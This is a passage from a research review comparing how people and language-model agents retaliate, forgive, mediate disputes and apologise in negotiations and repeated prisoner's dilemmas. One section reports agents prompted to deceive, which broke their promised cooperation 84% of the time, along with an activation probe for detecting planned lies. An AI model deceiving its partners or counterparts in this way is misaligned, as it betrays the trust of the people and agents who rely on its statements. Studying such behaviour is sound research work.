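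Groups of GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and a purpose-built statistical program then played from the same starting positions. The program estimated how much the other players valued their chips from the trades they accepted and refused, then proposed the trade with the highest expected gain for itself.

In the version with three colours, people achieved 59% of the largest possible joint gain and GPT-4o achieved 62%. People mostly offered about as many chips as they asked for, whereas the language models tended to offer more, sometimes five chips for one, and other models usually accepted. The statistical program asked for more than it offered and was often refused, but its groups achieved between 74% and 80% of the possible gain across the versions.

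A generous agent loses little in a group of identical agents, because it also receives the others' generous offers, but it could lose a lot against people. Qian and colleagues suggest that people who realise they are facing such a model may start to bargain harder instead of returning its concessions. The conquest game is consistent with this, since people gave little in it and won nearly twice as often as the average agent. But Qian and colleagues never mixed people and models, and both of their language models date from 2024.

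A model that trades softly may still punish unfair treatment. *Outraged AI* (2025) compares how readily people and four older models pay to punish an unfair split, and reports that the odds of punishing were about 12 times as high for OpenAI's o3-mini as for people. People punished more as the split became more unequal and less as punishing became more expensive. The models punished much more as soon as the split moved from 15–15 to 16–14, kept punishing at a high rate as splits became more unequal, and were less affected by the cost. These comparisons didn't involve negotiation, but if models behaved this way in one, a slightly greedy offer would provoke as much retaliation as an outrageous one.

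### Quarrels between a person and a model

In Hale and Gratch's mediation experiment, which also used the jersey dispute, 59 of the human sellers argued with a GPT-4o buyer without a mediator. The researchers gave the buyer's role to a model because many human buyers don't show the anger that usually leads to an impasse.

Disputes between a person and a language model failed 54% of the time, compared with 19% between two people and about 20% between two copies of GPT-4.1 or GPT-4.1 mini. Sellers had more to lose than in the original corpus, because a failed dispute now paid no bonus. The gap is large enough to take seriously, but it comes from separate studies with different participants and a different model. The failure rate also doesn't show who walked away or what provoked them.

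In one of the failed disputes, which had a human mediator, a human seller agreed to give the model a full refund if it returned the jersey, but he wanted an apology and complained that it had never got in touch. The model accepted the return but refused to apologise unless he admitted a mistake. He then withdrew the offer, telling it, "I don't negotiate with customers like this." The model walked away without insulting him back.

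The KODIS corpus has a much larger set of these quarrels. When participants had waited seven minutes without finding a partner, the program matched them with GPT-4, and Hale and colleagues list 749 such disputes. Hale and colleagues left these disputes out of their analysis of anger, and Kwon and colleagues left them out when they compared people with models. The conversations could show how often people returned the model's hostility and how often it returned theirs. The researchers implied that every partner was human and afterwards asked participants what they believed, so people who suspected a machine could also be compared with people who didn't. A comparison with human pairs would be rougher, because the model always wrote first, even when it was the seller.

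Outside negotiation, a model's answers can improve when people express anger at it. Bernays, Henriques Pereira and Menges (2026) asked people to express a particular emotion while ChatGPT helped them write a public response and consider an ethical dilemma. Its answers improved more when people expressed anger at it than when they stayed neutral, and even more when they praised it. This differs from returning hostility, but ChatGPT was acting as an assistant and had no interests of its own to defend.

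None of these experiments has measured, turn by turn, whether a person and a model make each other more hostile, so there is little direct evidence of such spirals.

### Models that step into human quarrels

Developers have put more work into models that calm quarrels between people. *LLMediator* (2023) describes an early system in which GPT-4 rewrote inflammatory messages in a milder tone and drafted messages for a mediator to send. *Robots in the Middle* (2024) tested GPT-4o's judgement on 50 hypothetical disputes, comparing its choice of intervention and the messages it drafted with those of people. Neither system had to handle angry people's reactions.

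Hale and Gratch's mediator did, at least with the seller. After every message, the small model GPT-5 mini rated from one to ten whether to intervene. If the score was above seven, the larger GPT-5 wrote an intervention. Fifty people recruited online, none of them professionally trained, mediated other disputes with almost the same instructions. Both the human and AI mediators could see each side's private priorities, which real disputants might prefer to keep to themselves.

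Sellers' negative emotion fell by about 0.3 of a standard deviation after the model's messages. Anger might have faded at those points anyway, so the researchers had GPT-5 mini mark where it would have intervened in disputes that had no mediator. Negative emotion did not fall significantly at the marked points, or after human mediators' messages. This makes it more likely that the model's messages calmed the sellers. But GPT-4.1 scored each reply with the earlier conversation as context, so the model's soothing message may have influenced the score.

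The model suggested a trade-off at 38% of its opportunities, compared with 7% for the human mediators. In one case, it proposed a choice between returning the jersey for a full refund and keeping it for a partial refund. The human mediators were more likely to say that both sides would have to compromise. When the parties' priorities left more room for trades, sellers scored more points with the model than with a human mediator, but the difference in the two sides' combined points was not quite statistically significant (*p* = 0.056).

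Human mediators didn't reduce walk-aways either, and 58% of the disputes they mediated failed. The buyer was always GPT-4o, so the experiment tested whether a model can calm a person who is arguing with another model. Two angry people might be harder to calm, and trained mediators would be harder for a model to outperform.

### Agents with engineered personalities

Vaccaro and Curhan propose "personality engineering", which means using agents with a set warmth and dominance. This would give researchers better control when studying how people respond to the other side in a spiral. A researcher might use a prompt, examples or further training to aim for 80 out of 100 on warmth and 30 on dominance, then check the result with questionnaires and human ratings. The agent can also stay very warm and very dominant at once, which people find hard to do.

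Researchers could assign these personalities at random to test whether coldness in an agent causes coldness in the person opposite. They could also give people and models the same counterpart, to compare how much trust warmth earns from each and how much resistance dominance provokes. Vaccaro and Curhan also suggest running large experiments between agents and using smaller human samples to correct the results. The correction matters because simulated and real candidates responded to different things in the hiring talks.

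The scales are less exact than they look. Vaccaro and Curhan warn that raising warmth from 60 to 70 may change an agent's behaviour more or less than raising it from 70 to 80, and that the same setting may produce different behaviour in another model.

Randomly assigning an agent's personality also doesn't isolate reciprocity, because personality can change the agent's demands along with its tone. Vaccaro and Curhan's idea of switching the personality partway through a negotiation is a better test. An even better test would randomise the tone of a single message, so that the buyer's third message in the jersey dispute is either civil or insulting but makes the same demand.

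Such an experiment would be feasible. If sellers answered the civil message with hostility 30% of the time and the insulting one 50% of the time, about 90 sellers in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Hale and Gratch recruited only slightly fewer sellers in total. Detecting a rise from 30% to 40% would take about 350 per group.

Researchers could test whether people retaliate less against a machine by telling half of each group that the buyer is a person, as Jiang and colleagues did. This would take at least twice as many participants, because the test would have to measure how much the buyer's label changes the effect of an insult.

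Researchers could test how a current model responds to a person's insult without recruiting new participants. They could replay KODIS disputes to the model with the insult either left in or reworded to be civil.

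## Retaliation, error and messages in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

People playing against GPT-5.2 rarely had to decide whether to forgive a defection. Researchers can force that decision by adding noise, a fixed chance that a player's move is the opposite of the one intended. Noise also exposes a weakness in tit-for-tat, because two players who only copy each other's last move can recover from a mistake only through another mistake.

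Most of the studies below use the same payoffs. Each player earns 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player earns 5 and the other earns nothing.

### How one mistake spreads

Suppose two tit-for-tat players are cooperating when the first defects by mistake in round 2.

| Round | First player | Second player | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cooperates | Cooperates | 3 and 3 |
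| 2 | Defects by mistake | Cooperates | 5 and 0 |
| 3 | Cooperates | Defects | 0 and 5 |
| 4 | Defects | Cooperates | 5 and 0 |
| 5 | Cooperates | Defects | 0 and 5 |

In round 3, the second player copies the mistaken defection, while the first copies the cooperation it received in round 2. In round 4 they swap again, and they keep taking turns punishing each other. Each averages 2.5 points a round instead of 3.

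Only another mistake can end the alternation. In round 6, the first player is due to defect and the second to cooperate. If the first player cooperates by mistake, mutual cooperation resumes. If the second defects by mistake, both players keep defecting until there is another mistake.

Over a long game, these repairs and breakdowns balance out. Let *x* be the share of rounds in which a player cooperates, and *e* the chance of a mistake. A tit-for-tat player cooperates either because the other player has just cooperated and nothing goes wrong, or because the other has just defected and the retaliation misfires:

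*x* = (1 − *e*)*x* + *e*(1 − *x*)

This simplifies to 2*ex* = *e*, so *x* is one half. The error rate cancels out, so rarer mistakes only slow the decline. With 10% noise, expected cooperation falls from 90% in the first round to 66% in the fifth and 55% in the tenth. With 1% noise, it is still 77% in the thirtieth round, but it also falls toward 50%. At that level, the four possible outcomes are equally common, and each player averages (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.25 points.

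### How often a player can afford to forgive

A *generous* tit-for-tat player always returns cooperation, and cooperates with probability *g* after the other player defects. If *g* is too high, the other player can profit by defecting on purpose.

One way to exploit a generous player is to defect once and then go back to cooperating. The defector gains 5 − 3 = 2 points in the first round. If the generous player retaliates in the next round, which happens with probability 1 − *g*, the defector loses 3 points. The defector therefore gains nothing on average when 3(1 − *g*) is at least 2, that is, when *g* is at most one third.

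The other way is to defect in every round. The defector then earns 5 points when forgiven and 1 otherwise, an average of 1 + 4*g*. This is no better than the 3 points from steady cooperation if *g* is at most one half.

A safe level of forgiveness has to satisfy both conditions. If *T* is the payoff for defecting alone, *R* for mutual cooperation, *P* for mutual defection and *S* for cooperating alone, the limit is:

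*g* = min[1 − (*T* − *R*)/(*R* − *S*), (*R* − *P*)/(*T* − *P*)]

With these payoffs, the limit is one third, the smaller of one third and one half. It applies when mistakes are rare and the game is long. If each round has only a 70% chance of leading to another, the threat of retaliation counts for 70% as much, and the limit drops to about 5%.

Forgiving a third of defections helps a great deal. Suppose a player cooperates with probability *p* after the other side's cooperation and *q* after its defection. Two such players settle at a cooperation rate of:

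*x* = *q*/(1 − *p* + *q*)

Under 10% noise, a tit-for-tat player cooperates with probability *p* = 0.9 after the other player cooperates and *q* = 0.1 after the other player defects, so two such players again cooperate half the time. If both forgive a third of defections, *q* rises to 0.37 and cooperation to 79%, not far below the 90% maximum that this noise allows.

### What 25 models do after a defection

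In work first released in 2023, Akata and colleagues provided early evidence that language models forgive too little. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) cites this work among studies showing that trust is hard to restore in models after a betrayal.

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) is the broadest measurement since then, covering 25 models from seven developers. The models played ten cooperation games, four of them versions of the prisoner's dilemma, mostly for ten rounds. The prompt stated the number of rounds and used neutral letters instead of the words "cooperate" and "defect". Affonso then calculated how often each model cooperated after the other side had cooperated (*p*) or defected (*q*), and sorted the models into types.

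| Model | After cooperation | After defection | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% | Strict reciprocator |
| GPT-5.4 | 64.8% | 4.8% | Strict reciprocator |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% | Grudge-holder |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.5% | 2.8% | Grudge-holder |
| GPT-4o mini | 67.2% | 18.3% | Moderate reciprocator |
| DeepSeek R1 | 50.7% | 22.8% | Moderate reciprocator |
| GPT-5.3 | 34.0% | 1.8% | Weak reciprocator |
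| GPT-5 nano | 2.1% | 1.0% | Unconditional defector |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% | Anti-reciprocator |

All but one of the 25 models cooperated more after cooperation than after defection, although for GPT-5 nano the difference was about one percentage point. The most forgiving model, Ministral 14B, forgave 24% of defections, and most models forgave fewer than 10%.

These low rates of forgiveness reduce long-run cooperation more than they might seem to. If two copies of Claude Opus 4.6 chose their moves using only the model's two rates, their cooperation would eventually settle at 38%. Two copies of GPT-4o mini would settle at a similar level, 36%, because they return cooperation much less often but forgive four times as often. Two copies of Gemini 3 Flash would settle at 2%. Real models look further back than one move, so these figures illustrate how rarely forgiving reduces cooperation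 and don't predict how the models would play.

The data don't fully support the label "grudge-holder". Affonso compares these models to the unforgiving grim trigger strategy, but tit-for-tat doesn't cooperate straight after a defection either. The two strategies differ only when the opponent goes back to cooperating, so the rate of cooperation immediately after a defection can't distinguish them. The counts are also small, with Claude Opus 4.6 cooperating after about 8 of 179 defections and Gemini 3 Pro after about 5 of 181. GPT-4.1, with a rate of 1.5%, meets the stated definition of a grudge-holder but is listed as a strict reciprocator.

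Llama's odd pattern may come from pooling results from different games. In one of the ten, players decide whether to go to a bar that is worth visiting only when it isn't crowded, so doing the opposite of everyone else makes sense.

Knowing when the game would end also affected the results. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 54% of the time in round nine and never in round ten, when nobody could retaliate. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in round ten. If Gemini's opponents were equally cooperative throughout, leaving out the last round would raise its rate of cooperating after its opponent cooperated from 78% to about 87%, close to the rates of the larger Claude models.

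Comparisons of overall cooperation are less reliable, because the models faced different opponents. Nine frontier models played only scripted strategies, while the other 16 also played one another. Of the moves that Claude Opus 4.6 responded to, 72% were cooperative, compared with 50% for the cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5. If Haiku had faced the same mix of moves as Opus, and had kept its rates of cooperating after cooperation and after defection, it would have cooperated 51% of the time instead of 37%. That would close almost half of the gap between them. The models partly caused the difference in the mix themselves, since opponents like tit-for-tat defect in response to defection. Even so, the gap is weaker evidence than it appears for Affonso's suggestion that more capable models cooperate more.

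When two players had to divide a sum, how much a model demanded did not depend on how often it cooperated in the other games, so a cooperative model may still bargain hard.

### Changes between generations

Cooperation fell across successive OpenAI "mini" models, from 50% in GPT-4o mini to 39% in GPT-4.1 mini and 6% in GPT-5 mini. It rose across Google's Flash models, from 8% in Gemini 2.0 to 29% in Gemini 2.5 and 57% in Gemini 3. All six models were in the group that also played one another, so these comparisons are fairer than the one between Opus and Haiku.

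The rates of returning cooperation and forgiving defection did not rise and fall together across model versions. GPT-4.1 mini returned cooperation almost as often as GPT-4o mini (63% against 67%) but forgave less often (6% against 18%). GPT-5 mini returned cooperation only 11% of the time. Gemini 3 Flash returned cooperation much more often than Gemini 2.5 Flash (84% against 54%) but forgave much less often (0.3% against 11%). A newer model can therefore cooperate more overall and still be more likely to get stuck in mutual defection after a mistake.

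Cooperation fell eightfold from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini, while defection rose from about 50% to 94%. Affonso overstates this change in warning that a company switching from the first model to the second would find the new one defecting 33 times as often. That figure is the ratio between the cooperation rates of GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 nano, a smaller model.

Larger models showed no steady trend. GPT-4.1 cooperated 54% of the time, GPT-5.3 23% and GPT-5.4 48%. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 56% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 36%. The four frontier Claude models stayed between 69% and 72%.

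### Two agents with and without messages

None of those games let players explain a defection. *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026) added both noise and messages. Its agents ran on Gemma 3 12B, the model also used in the road-space bargaining, and played with 10% noise. The prompt said that either player might sometimes take an unintended action. It also said that each round had a 70% chance of being followed by another, although every game lasted 30 rounds.

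Each pairing played 15 games with messages and 15 without. In the games with messages, each agent wrote one sentence after choosing its move, and the other agent read it before the next round. These messages were cheap talk, meaning that sending one didn't lower an agent's score or commit it to a move. The researchers told some agents to be benevolent, which meant not deceiving or exploiting the other player, and told others to mislead the other player for their own benefit. Neutral agents had no aim beyond earning points.

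Cooperation collapsed in one silent game between neutral agents. Both cooperated for the first few rounds. In round 6, one defected to "probe the opponent's strategy", which it called a "calculated risk". The other retaliated, and their moves stopped matching, with one returning to cooperation just as the other retaliated. By round 20, each had concluded in its private reasoning that the other was unlikely to cooperate again, and both then defected until the end.

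Two tit-for-tat players would probably have escaped mutual defection. With 10% noise, there is a 19% chance in every round that at least one of two defecting players cooperates by accident, and a tit-for-tat opponent would then cooperate in the next round. The neutral agents were harsher. When Tirapongprasert and colleagues compared the agents' play without messages to known strategies, the best matches included one that defects twice in response to each defection.

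In a game with messages, two neutral agents also defected against each other in rounds 16 and 17. One of them wrote that it was defecting this round but hoped both could cooperate from then on. Both resumed cooperating in round 18 and mostly continued until the end.

The researchers picked these two games as illustrations, but the totals show the same pattern. After a round in which both agents defected, a neutral agent returned to cooperation 9% of the time without messages and 22% of the time with them. The 95% intervals, 5% to 14% and 18% to 27%, don't overlap. Messages may help partly by letting both agents return in the same round. An agent that returns alone usually earns nothing, and if two agents each returned 22% of the time independently, they would return together only about 5% of the time.

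The gain was still modest. Neutral pairs averaged 2.33 points a round in what appear to be the games with messages, so messages seem to have raised their scores only to about the level of exact tit-for-tat, which copes badly with noise. Two exact tit-for-tat players would have averaged 2.37 over the same 30 rounds, and two who forgave a third of defections would settle at about 2.74.

Messages helped only because the neutral and benevolent agents were honest. After signalling that they would cooperate, neutral agents defected about 1% of the time, benevolent agents never did, and deceptive agents did 84% of the time. An honest agent's message removed about half a bit of uncertainty about its next move (a full bit would settle a choice between two equally likely moves), while a deceptive agent's message removed 0.02 bits.

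Lying did not help agents whose partner could retaliate. Deceptive agents earned 1.69 points a round against neutral agents, while neutral agents earned 2.33 against each other. Deceptive agents did much better in the same paper's four-player game, where the other players could not withhold a shared benefit from them.

A deliberately broken promise and an honest mistake look the same to the other player, so Tirapongprasert and colleagues looked for a difference inside the model. The deceptive agents' private reasoning did not reveal whether a promise was a lie. A classifier that read the model's internal activations separated planned lies from accidental defections perfectly. But the activations came from the point where the model states its move, so the classifier may have detected little more than the word the model was about to write. The test also included only 25 accidental defections.

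### Which agents would take over

The researchers then asked which of the three kinds of agent would spread if successful ones multiplied. They calculated how each kind's share would change from the average payoffs in the games already played, without simulating an evolving population. They used a standard equation in which a kind becomes more common whenever it earns more than the population average.

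| Average points per round | Against neutral | Against deceptive | Against benevolent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 2.33 | 1.55 | 1.84 |
| Deceptive | 1.69 | 1.45 | 1.63 |
| Benevolent | 2.34 | 1.68 | 1.90 |

Each column shows which type would do best against that column's type. In a population of deceivers, each earns 1.45 but a benevolent newcomer earns 1.68, so benevolent agents spread. In a benevolent population, residents earn 1.90, more than a newcomer of either other type. To allow for the small number of games, the team resampled them 2,000 times. With messages, an all-benevolent population was stable in 70% of the samples and deceivers died out. Without messages, an all-neutral population was stable in 86% and an all-deceptive one in 26%.

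Tirapongprasert and colleagues describe this as a flow towards benevolent cooperators, which makes the outcome sound kinder than it is. The benevolent agents were honest but not very forgiving. They intended to cooperate in only 33% of rounds with messages, and their play resembled a tough variant of tit-for-tat. A population of only benevolent agents would earn 1.90 points a round, less than the 2.33 earned by the neutral population they could replace. That replacement also depends on the difference between 2.34 and 2.33, which is far too small to trust with 15 games per pairing.

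### Messages can also reduce cooperation

Not every model responds to messages as Gemma does. In *When Numbers Start Talking*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2026) had pairs of agents play ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs presented as penalties to minimise. Some pairs exchanged ordinary sentences, some exchanged strings of numbers with no agreed meaning, and some exchanged no messages.

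In the final round, pairs of DeepSeek-V3 agents with "selfish" personalities cooperated at least 88% of the time when they exchanged numbers, but only 18% of the time when they exchanged sentences. GPT-4o agents, by contrast, cooperated more with sentences than with numbers whenever at least one agent was selfish. With Claude Haiku 4.5, any messages raised final-round cooperation above the silent level, even random numbers inserted by a program. Cooperation can therefore rise even when the agents tell each other nothing. An experiment on messages needs a condition with meaningless messages, which Tirapongprasert and colleagues did not include.

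Final-round cooperation is also a narrow measure, since the agents knew the game was about to end. It doesn't show whether messages helped them resume cooperating after an earlier defection.

### The same model under different prompts

All of these results describe a model under a particular prompt. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested how much the prompt matters by having two copies of a model play ten rounds with the usual payoffs and no noise. The prompt gave each agent a persona that tries to maximise its long-term payoff, looks for patterns to exploit in the opponent's play, and adjusts its strategy to gain an advantage. The team wrote this persona as a short paragraph, as a bulleted list and as a table.

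GPT-5.2 cooperated in 98% of rounds with the paragraph, 23% with the list and 97% with the table.

In other tests, the team changed how the prompt described the game (for example, by calling defection "exploiting" the other person) or how it laid out the history of earlier rounds. Each figure below is the largest gap in cooperation between any two versions, in percentage points, over 30 games per version. An asterisk marks gaps that were not statistically significant.

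| What changed | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format of the persona | 75.2 | 77.7 | 36.0 | 7.7 |
| Description of the game | 19.3 | 3.3 | 9.0* | 8.8 |
| Format of the history | 6.2 | 2.7* | 13.8* | 1.0* |

The paragraph, list and table versions of the persona are worded differently. The paragraph ends with "while staying competitive", but the list has a separate instruction to stay strategic and competitive. That might explain some of the drop in cooperation, but the table contains the same instruction, and GPT-5.2 almost always cooperated when given the table. Some of the game descriptions also differ in substance. One calls cooperation the safer choice, although a defector is sure of at least 1 point and a cooperator may get nothing.

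Even the unchanged parts of the prompt may not have had the same effect in both tests. Moral language raised GPT-5.2's cooperation rate by 19.3 points, so the rate without it must have been 80.7% or below. But in the persona test, the model cooperated 98.2% of the time with the same paragraph persona. Presumably some other detail differed between the two tests.

A change of layout may matter so much partly because two reciprocating players magnify small differences. In the formula for long-run cooperation, a pair with a *p* of 0.99 and a *q* of 0.05 settles at 83% cooperation. Lowering each rate by 4 points, to 0.95 and 0.01, reduces that to 17%. The opening move can matter even more, because two tit-for-tat players who both start by defecting will never cooperate unless one makes a mistake.

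Ye and colleagues looked for such magnification by comparing these games with games against four scripted opponents. Switching GPT-5.2 from the paragraph to the list changed its cooperation by an average of 27 points against the scripts and 75 points against a copy of itself. Switching it to the table changed cooperation by 59 points against the scripts but only 1 point against a copy.

That second result is hard to attribute to interaction alone. In an earlier paper on the same experiments, *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.2 played against a script that always cooperates and earned 2 points a round more with the table than with the paragraph. It could gain that much only by defecting in every round, including the first. Against a copy of itself, the same persona cooperated 97% of the time, so it must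 usually have cooperated in the first round. Since no agent knows anything about its opponent's play in round one, the prompts in the two settings must have differed in some way that affected the model. The comparison therefore mixes that difference with the effect of having a partner that reacts.

These swings make it risky to describe a model as cooperative or vengeful by nature. The most and least cooperative of the 25 models in Affonso's ranking were 70 points apart, while reformatting one persona moved Claude Haiku 4.5 by 78 points. Affonso calls the differences between models "strategic personalities", but did not run the planned tests with other framings and personas at scale. The ranking used no persona, so it may be more stable than the results with one, but this is untested. The changes between generations were also measured with a single style of prompt.

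*Stop Drawing Scientific Claims* argues that the required checks should depend on the claim. Showing that a spiral can happen requires fewer checks than explaining why it happens or recommending a policy. One of these checks is testing several models, since an audit of DeepSeek alone would have found little wrong with the persona prompt.

The audits measured overall cooperation and payoffs, but not whether retaliation is equally sensitive to changes in the prompt. A model might return cooperation and punish defection at about the same rates under every prompt and change only its opening move. Calculating these two rates separately for each version of the prompt would settle this, and the recorded moves are enough to do so.

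## Apologies and compensation after a defection

After a defection, a player can apologise before the next round. If the other player believes the apology, it could prevent the alternating punishment that two tit-for-tat players get stuck in after a mistake. But a player that plans to defect again can apologise just as easily as one that doesn't, so the other player has a reason to ignore the apology.

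### Why paying makes an apology more credible

Rosenstock and O'Connor (2018), in *When It's Good to Feel Bad*, explain how an apology that lowers the apologizer's payoff can separate players who mean to cooperate from those who mean to defect again. The first kind takes this loss once and gets a long run of cooperation in return, while the second has to take it after every defection, each time for only one more chance to exploit the other player.

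Ohtsubo and Watanabe (2009), in *Do Sincere Apologies Need to Be Costly?*, express this as a condition. Let *E* be the gain from exploiting the other player once, *C* the gain from one round of cooperation and *w* the chance of another round. An apology that costs *A* is credible if:

*E* < *A* < *C* × *w*/(1 − *w*)

If *w* is the probability of another round after each one, the expected number of future rounds is *w*/(1 − *w*), which is 4 when *w* is 80%. Suppose exploitation gains 6 points once and cooperation gains 4 points per round. A defector who apologizes then has to give up more than 6 points, or exploiting and apologizing would still be profitable, but less than the 16 points expected from future cooperation.

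The minimum effective compensation was lower in simulations. In *Apology and forgiveness evolve to resolve failures in cooperative agreements*, Martinez-Vaquero, Han and colleagues (2015) simulated players who agreed to cooperate, occasionally made mistakes and paid compensation when they apologised. Cooperation thrived when the compensation exceeded what a player gave up by not defecting. When it was smaller, players who defected and apologised every time took over.

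A prior agreement to cooperate also matters. In *Why Is It So Hard to Say Sorry?*, Han, Pereira and colleagues simulated players who first committed to cooperate and owed a penalty if they broke the commitment without apologising. Honest apologisers dominated 75% of the time. Without commitments, they dominated 23% of the time, and players that accepted apologies but never made any dominated 48%.

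People also respond to compensation. In *When Talk Is Not Cheap*, Bottom, Gibson and colleagues (2002) had students play a repeated prisoner's dilemma against a program they believed was a person. The program cooperated, defected for several rounds and then apologised. Some students received only the apology, while others could also defect for one or two rounds while the program cooperated. In the last five rounds, students cooperated an average of 2.16 times after the apology alone, 3.50 times after one round of compensation and 3.32 times after two. The amount of compensation made little difference. Every student received an apology, so the experiment doesn't show what effect the apology itself had.

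### A test with four models

Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026), in *From Apology to Action*, tested apologies with GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Mistral Large 3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each playing a copy of itself. The researchers told the agents how the first round had ended, without having them play it, and each agent decided whether to send an apology of up to 30 words. Each agent also chose a reason for its decision from a list that included remorse and repairing trust. Both agents saw the messages and reasons before each made one final move.

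The scores were penalties, so lower was better. In all three versions of the game, an agent that defected alone got 0 and its victim got 10.

| | Conventional | Mild | Harsh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2 each | 2 each | 5 each |
| Both defect | 6 each | 8 each | 8 each |

In the Harsh version, two agents that take turns exploiting each other average 5 points a round, the same as if they cooperated throughout, so they would gain nothing by stopping. Han and colleagues give the usual definition of a repeated prisoner's dilemma, which excludes such payoffs.

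In 480 game records, the agents received only the outcome of the last round. In another 7,680, they also received the outcome of the round before that and whether each agent had apologised in it. The researchers invented these histories too. A second experiment, which let apologising agents pay compensation, added 480 records without a history, for a total of 8,640.

### Apologies that cost nothing

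GPT-5.5 and Gemini apologised almost every time they had defected, and rarely otherwise. Without a history, Claude apologised in 17 of 30 records after defecting alone, and in 6 of 30 after its partner had exploited it. Mistral apologised in all 60 of these records.

When there had been an earlier round, Claude tended to return apologies. After defecting alone, it apologised about 70% of the time if both agents had apologised in the earlier round, but 23% of the time if only Claude had. Because the researchers assigned these histories, the gap is good evidence of reciprocity.

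In this first experiment, Claude also apologised after mutual cooperation, but only in the Harsh game, where each agent loses 5 points when both cooperate. Claude may have apologised because it misread the game. In the compensation experiment, it apologised after mutual cooperation in 10 of 30 records, and both agents then defected in all 10. In one message, Claude proposed "cooperating with mutual OptionA" to reduce both penalties, but Option A was defection, and the penalties would have increased if both agents had chosen it.

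The next table shows how often agents cooperated after an apology, with and without a history combined.

| | Apologiser, after defecting alone | Its victim | Apologiser, after both defected | Its partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73% | 76% | 79% | 87% |
| GPT-5.5 | 96% | 66% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 46% | 99% | 100% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 48% | 21% | 49% | 50% |

GPT-5.5 and Gemini almost always kept to the spirit of their apologies, but their victims often retaliated anyway. After mutual defection, both models nearly always returned to cooperation.

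After one-sided defections, only Claude left out the apology often enough to allow a useful comparison. Its victims cooperated 76% of the time after an apology and 46% without one. The histories may explain part of this gap, since a friendlier earlier round could have made both an apology and forgiveness more likely. But victims also cooperated more after an apology in the records without a history.

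Even the 46% is high compared with Affonso's games, in which Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated after fewer than 5% of defections. The newer model may be more forgiving, but a prompt that asks about apologies may also make any model more conciliatory. Ufeoshi and colleagues let agents apologise in every condition, so they can't separate these explanations.

Mistral's apologies were a poor guide to its next move. After its partner exploited it, Mistral almost always apologised but then cooperated only 20% of the time. After mutual defection, it cooperated 49% of the time if it had apologised and 94% if it hadn't. Its stated reasons were also a poor guide. When agents with a history had defected alone and gave repairing trust as their reason, mutual cooperation followed about 23% of the time for Mistral, compared with about 74% for Claude.

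### Apologies with compensation

In the second experiment, an apologising agent could take on some of the other agent's penalty. For example, if one agent defects alone, it has a penalty of 0 and the other has 10. If the defector takes on 5 of those points, both end up with 5. When both agents take on points, only the difference between the two amounts changes their penalties. If each takes on 2 points after mutual defection in the Conventional game, both penalties stay at 6.

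The program capped each payment at the other side's penalty. An exploiter's penalty was 0, so its victim couldn't pay it anything. This is why no model made a positive payment after its partner had exploited it, as Ufeoshi and colleagues report. Mistral chose to compensate in all 30 such records, and the cap may also explain why the program recorded a payment of 0 each time.

All four models apologised every time they defected alone, but they differed in how often they paid compensation. The last three columns cover only the records with a payment.

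| | Paid | Average payment | Payer cooperated | Victim cooperated | Both cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14 of 30 | 3.7 | 36% | 43% | 21% |
| GPT-5.5 | 29 of 30 | 4.4 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8 of 30 | 5.0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 30 of 30 | 3.5 | 60% | 3% | 3% |

Gemini provides the best evidence that paying helps. Its victims cooperated in all 8 records with a payment and in only 4 of the 22 without one, although the apologiser cooperated in all 30. Ufeoshi and colleagues describe their results as associations because the agents chose whether to pay. But in this experiment the two agents had no history and made their apology decisions separately. Whether a victim faced a copy of Gemini that paid depended only on chance and the version of the game, and models paid at similar rates in all three versions. The gap is too large to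 be a coincidence. Some of it may still be due to wording, since an agent that pays can also mention its payment.

Gemini's free apologies may have been less convincing when it had the option to pay. Its victims cooperated after 46% of free apologies in the first experiment, where paying was impossible, and after 18% in the second. This comparison is rough because most records in the first experiment included a history. In one record, Gemini promised to cooperate but wrote that it could not take on extra penalty points, and its partner defected.

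GPT-5.5 paid compensation so consistently that there are almost no unpaid cases for comparison. For Claude, mutual cooperation followed 3 of 14 apologies with compensation and 9 of 16 without. This difference could be due to chance, but it doesn't suggest that paying helped.

Mistral's victims retaliated in 29 of 30 records despite the payment. Mistral was also the only model to pay after mutual defection. It did so every time, paying an average of 2.0, and both agents defected again in 70% of those records.

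### Where the results fit the theory

Gemini's results fit the idea that a costly apology is more credible than a free one. Mistral's results also make some sense, because a payment helps a victim identify a cooperative partner only if partners that plan to defect are less likely to pay. Mistral paid whenever it had defected, so its payments couldn't show which copies would cooperate next.

The amounts fit less well with Ohtsubo and Watanabe's condition that a credible apology must cost more than the agent would save by exploiting its partner once more. If retaliation leads to mutual defection, that saving is 6 points in the Conventional game and 8 in the other two. The average payments were between 3.5 and 5.0 points, so an agent that meant to defect again could have paid them and still come out ahead, yet GPT-5.5 and Gemini victims forgave every time.

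The threshold that Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues found is easier to meet. Against a cooperative partner, an agent scores 2 points more by defecting than by cooperating in the Conventional and Mild games, and 5 more in the Harsh game. If it defects every round, gives up 4 points in compensation each time and is always forgiven, it scores less than it would by cooperating in the first two games but more in the Harsh one. Compensation of this size should therefore be least convincing in the Harsh game. Claude and Mistral did cooperate least after apologising in that game, although those figures include apologies made without compensation. GPT-5.5 and Gemini cooperated in nearly all cases in all three games.

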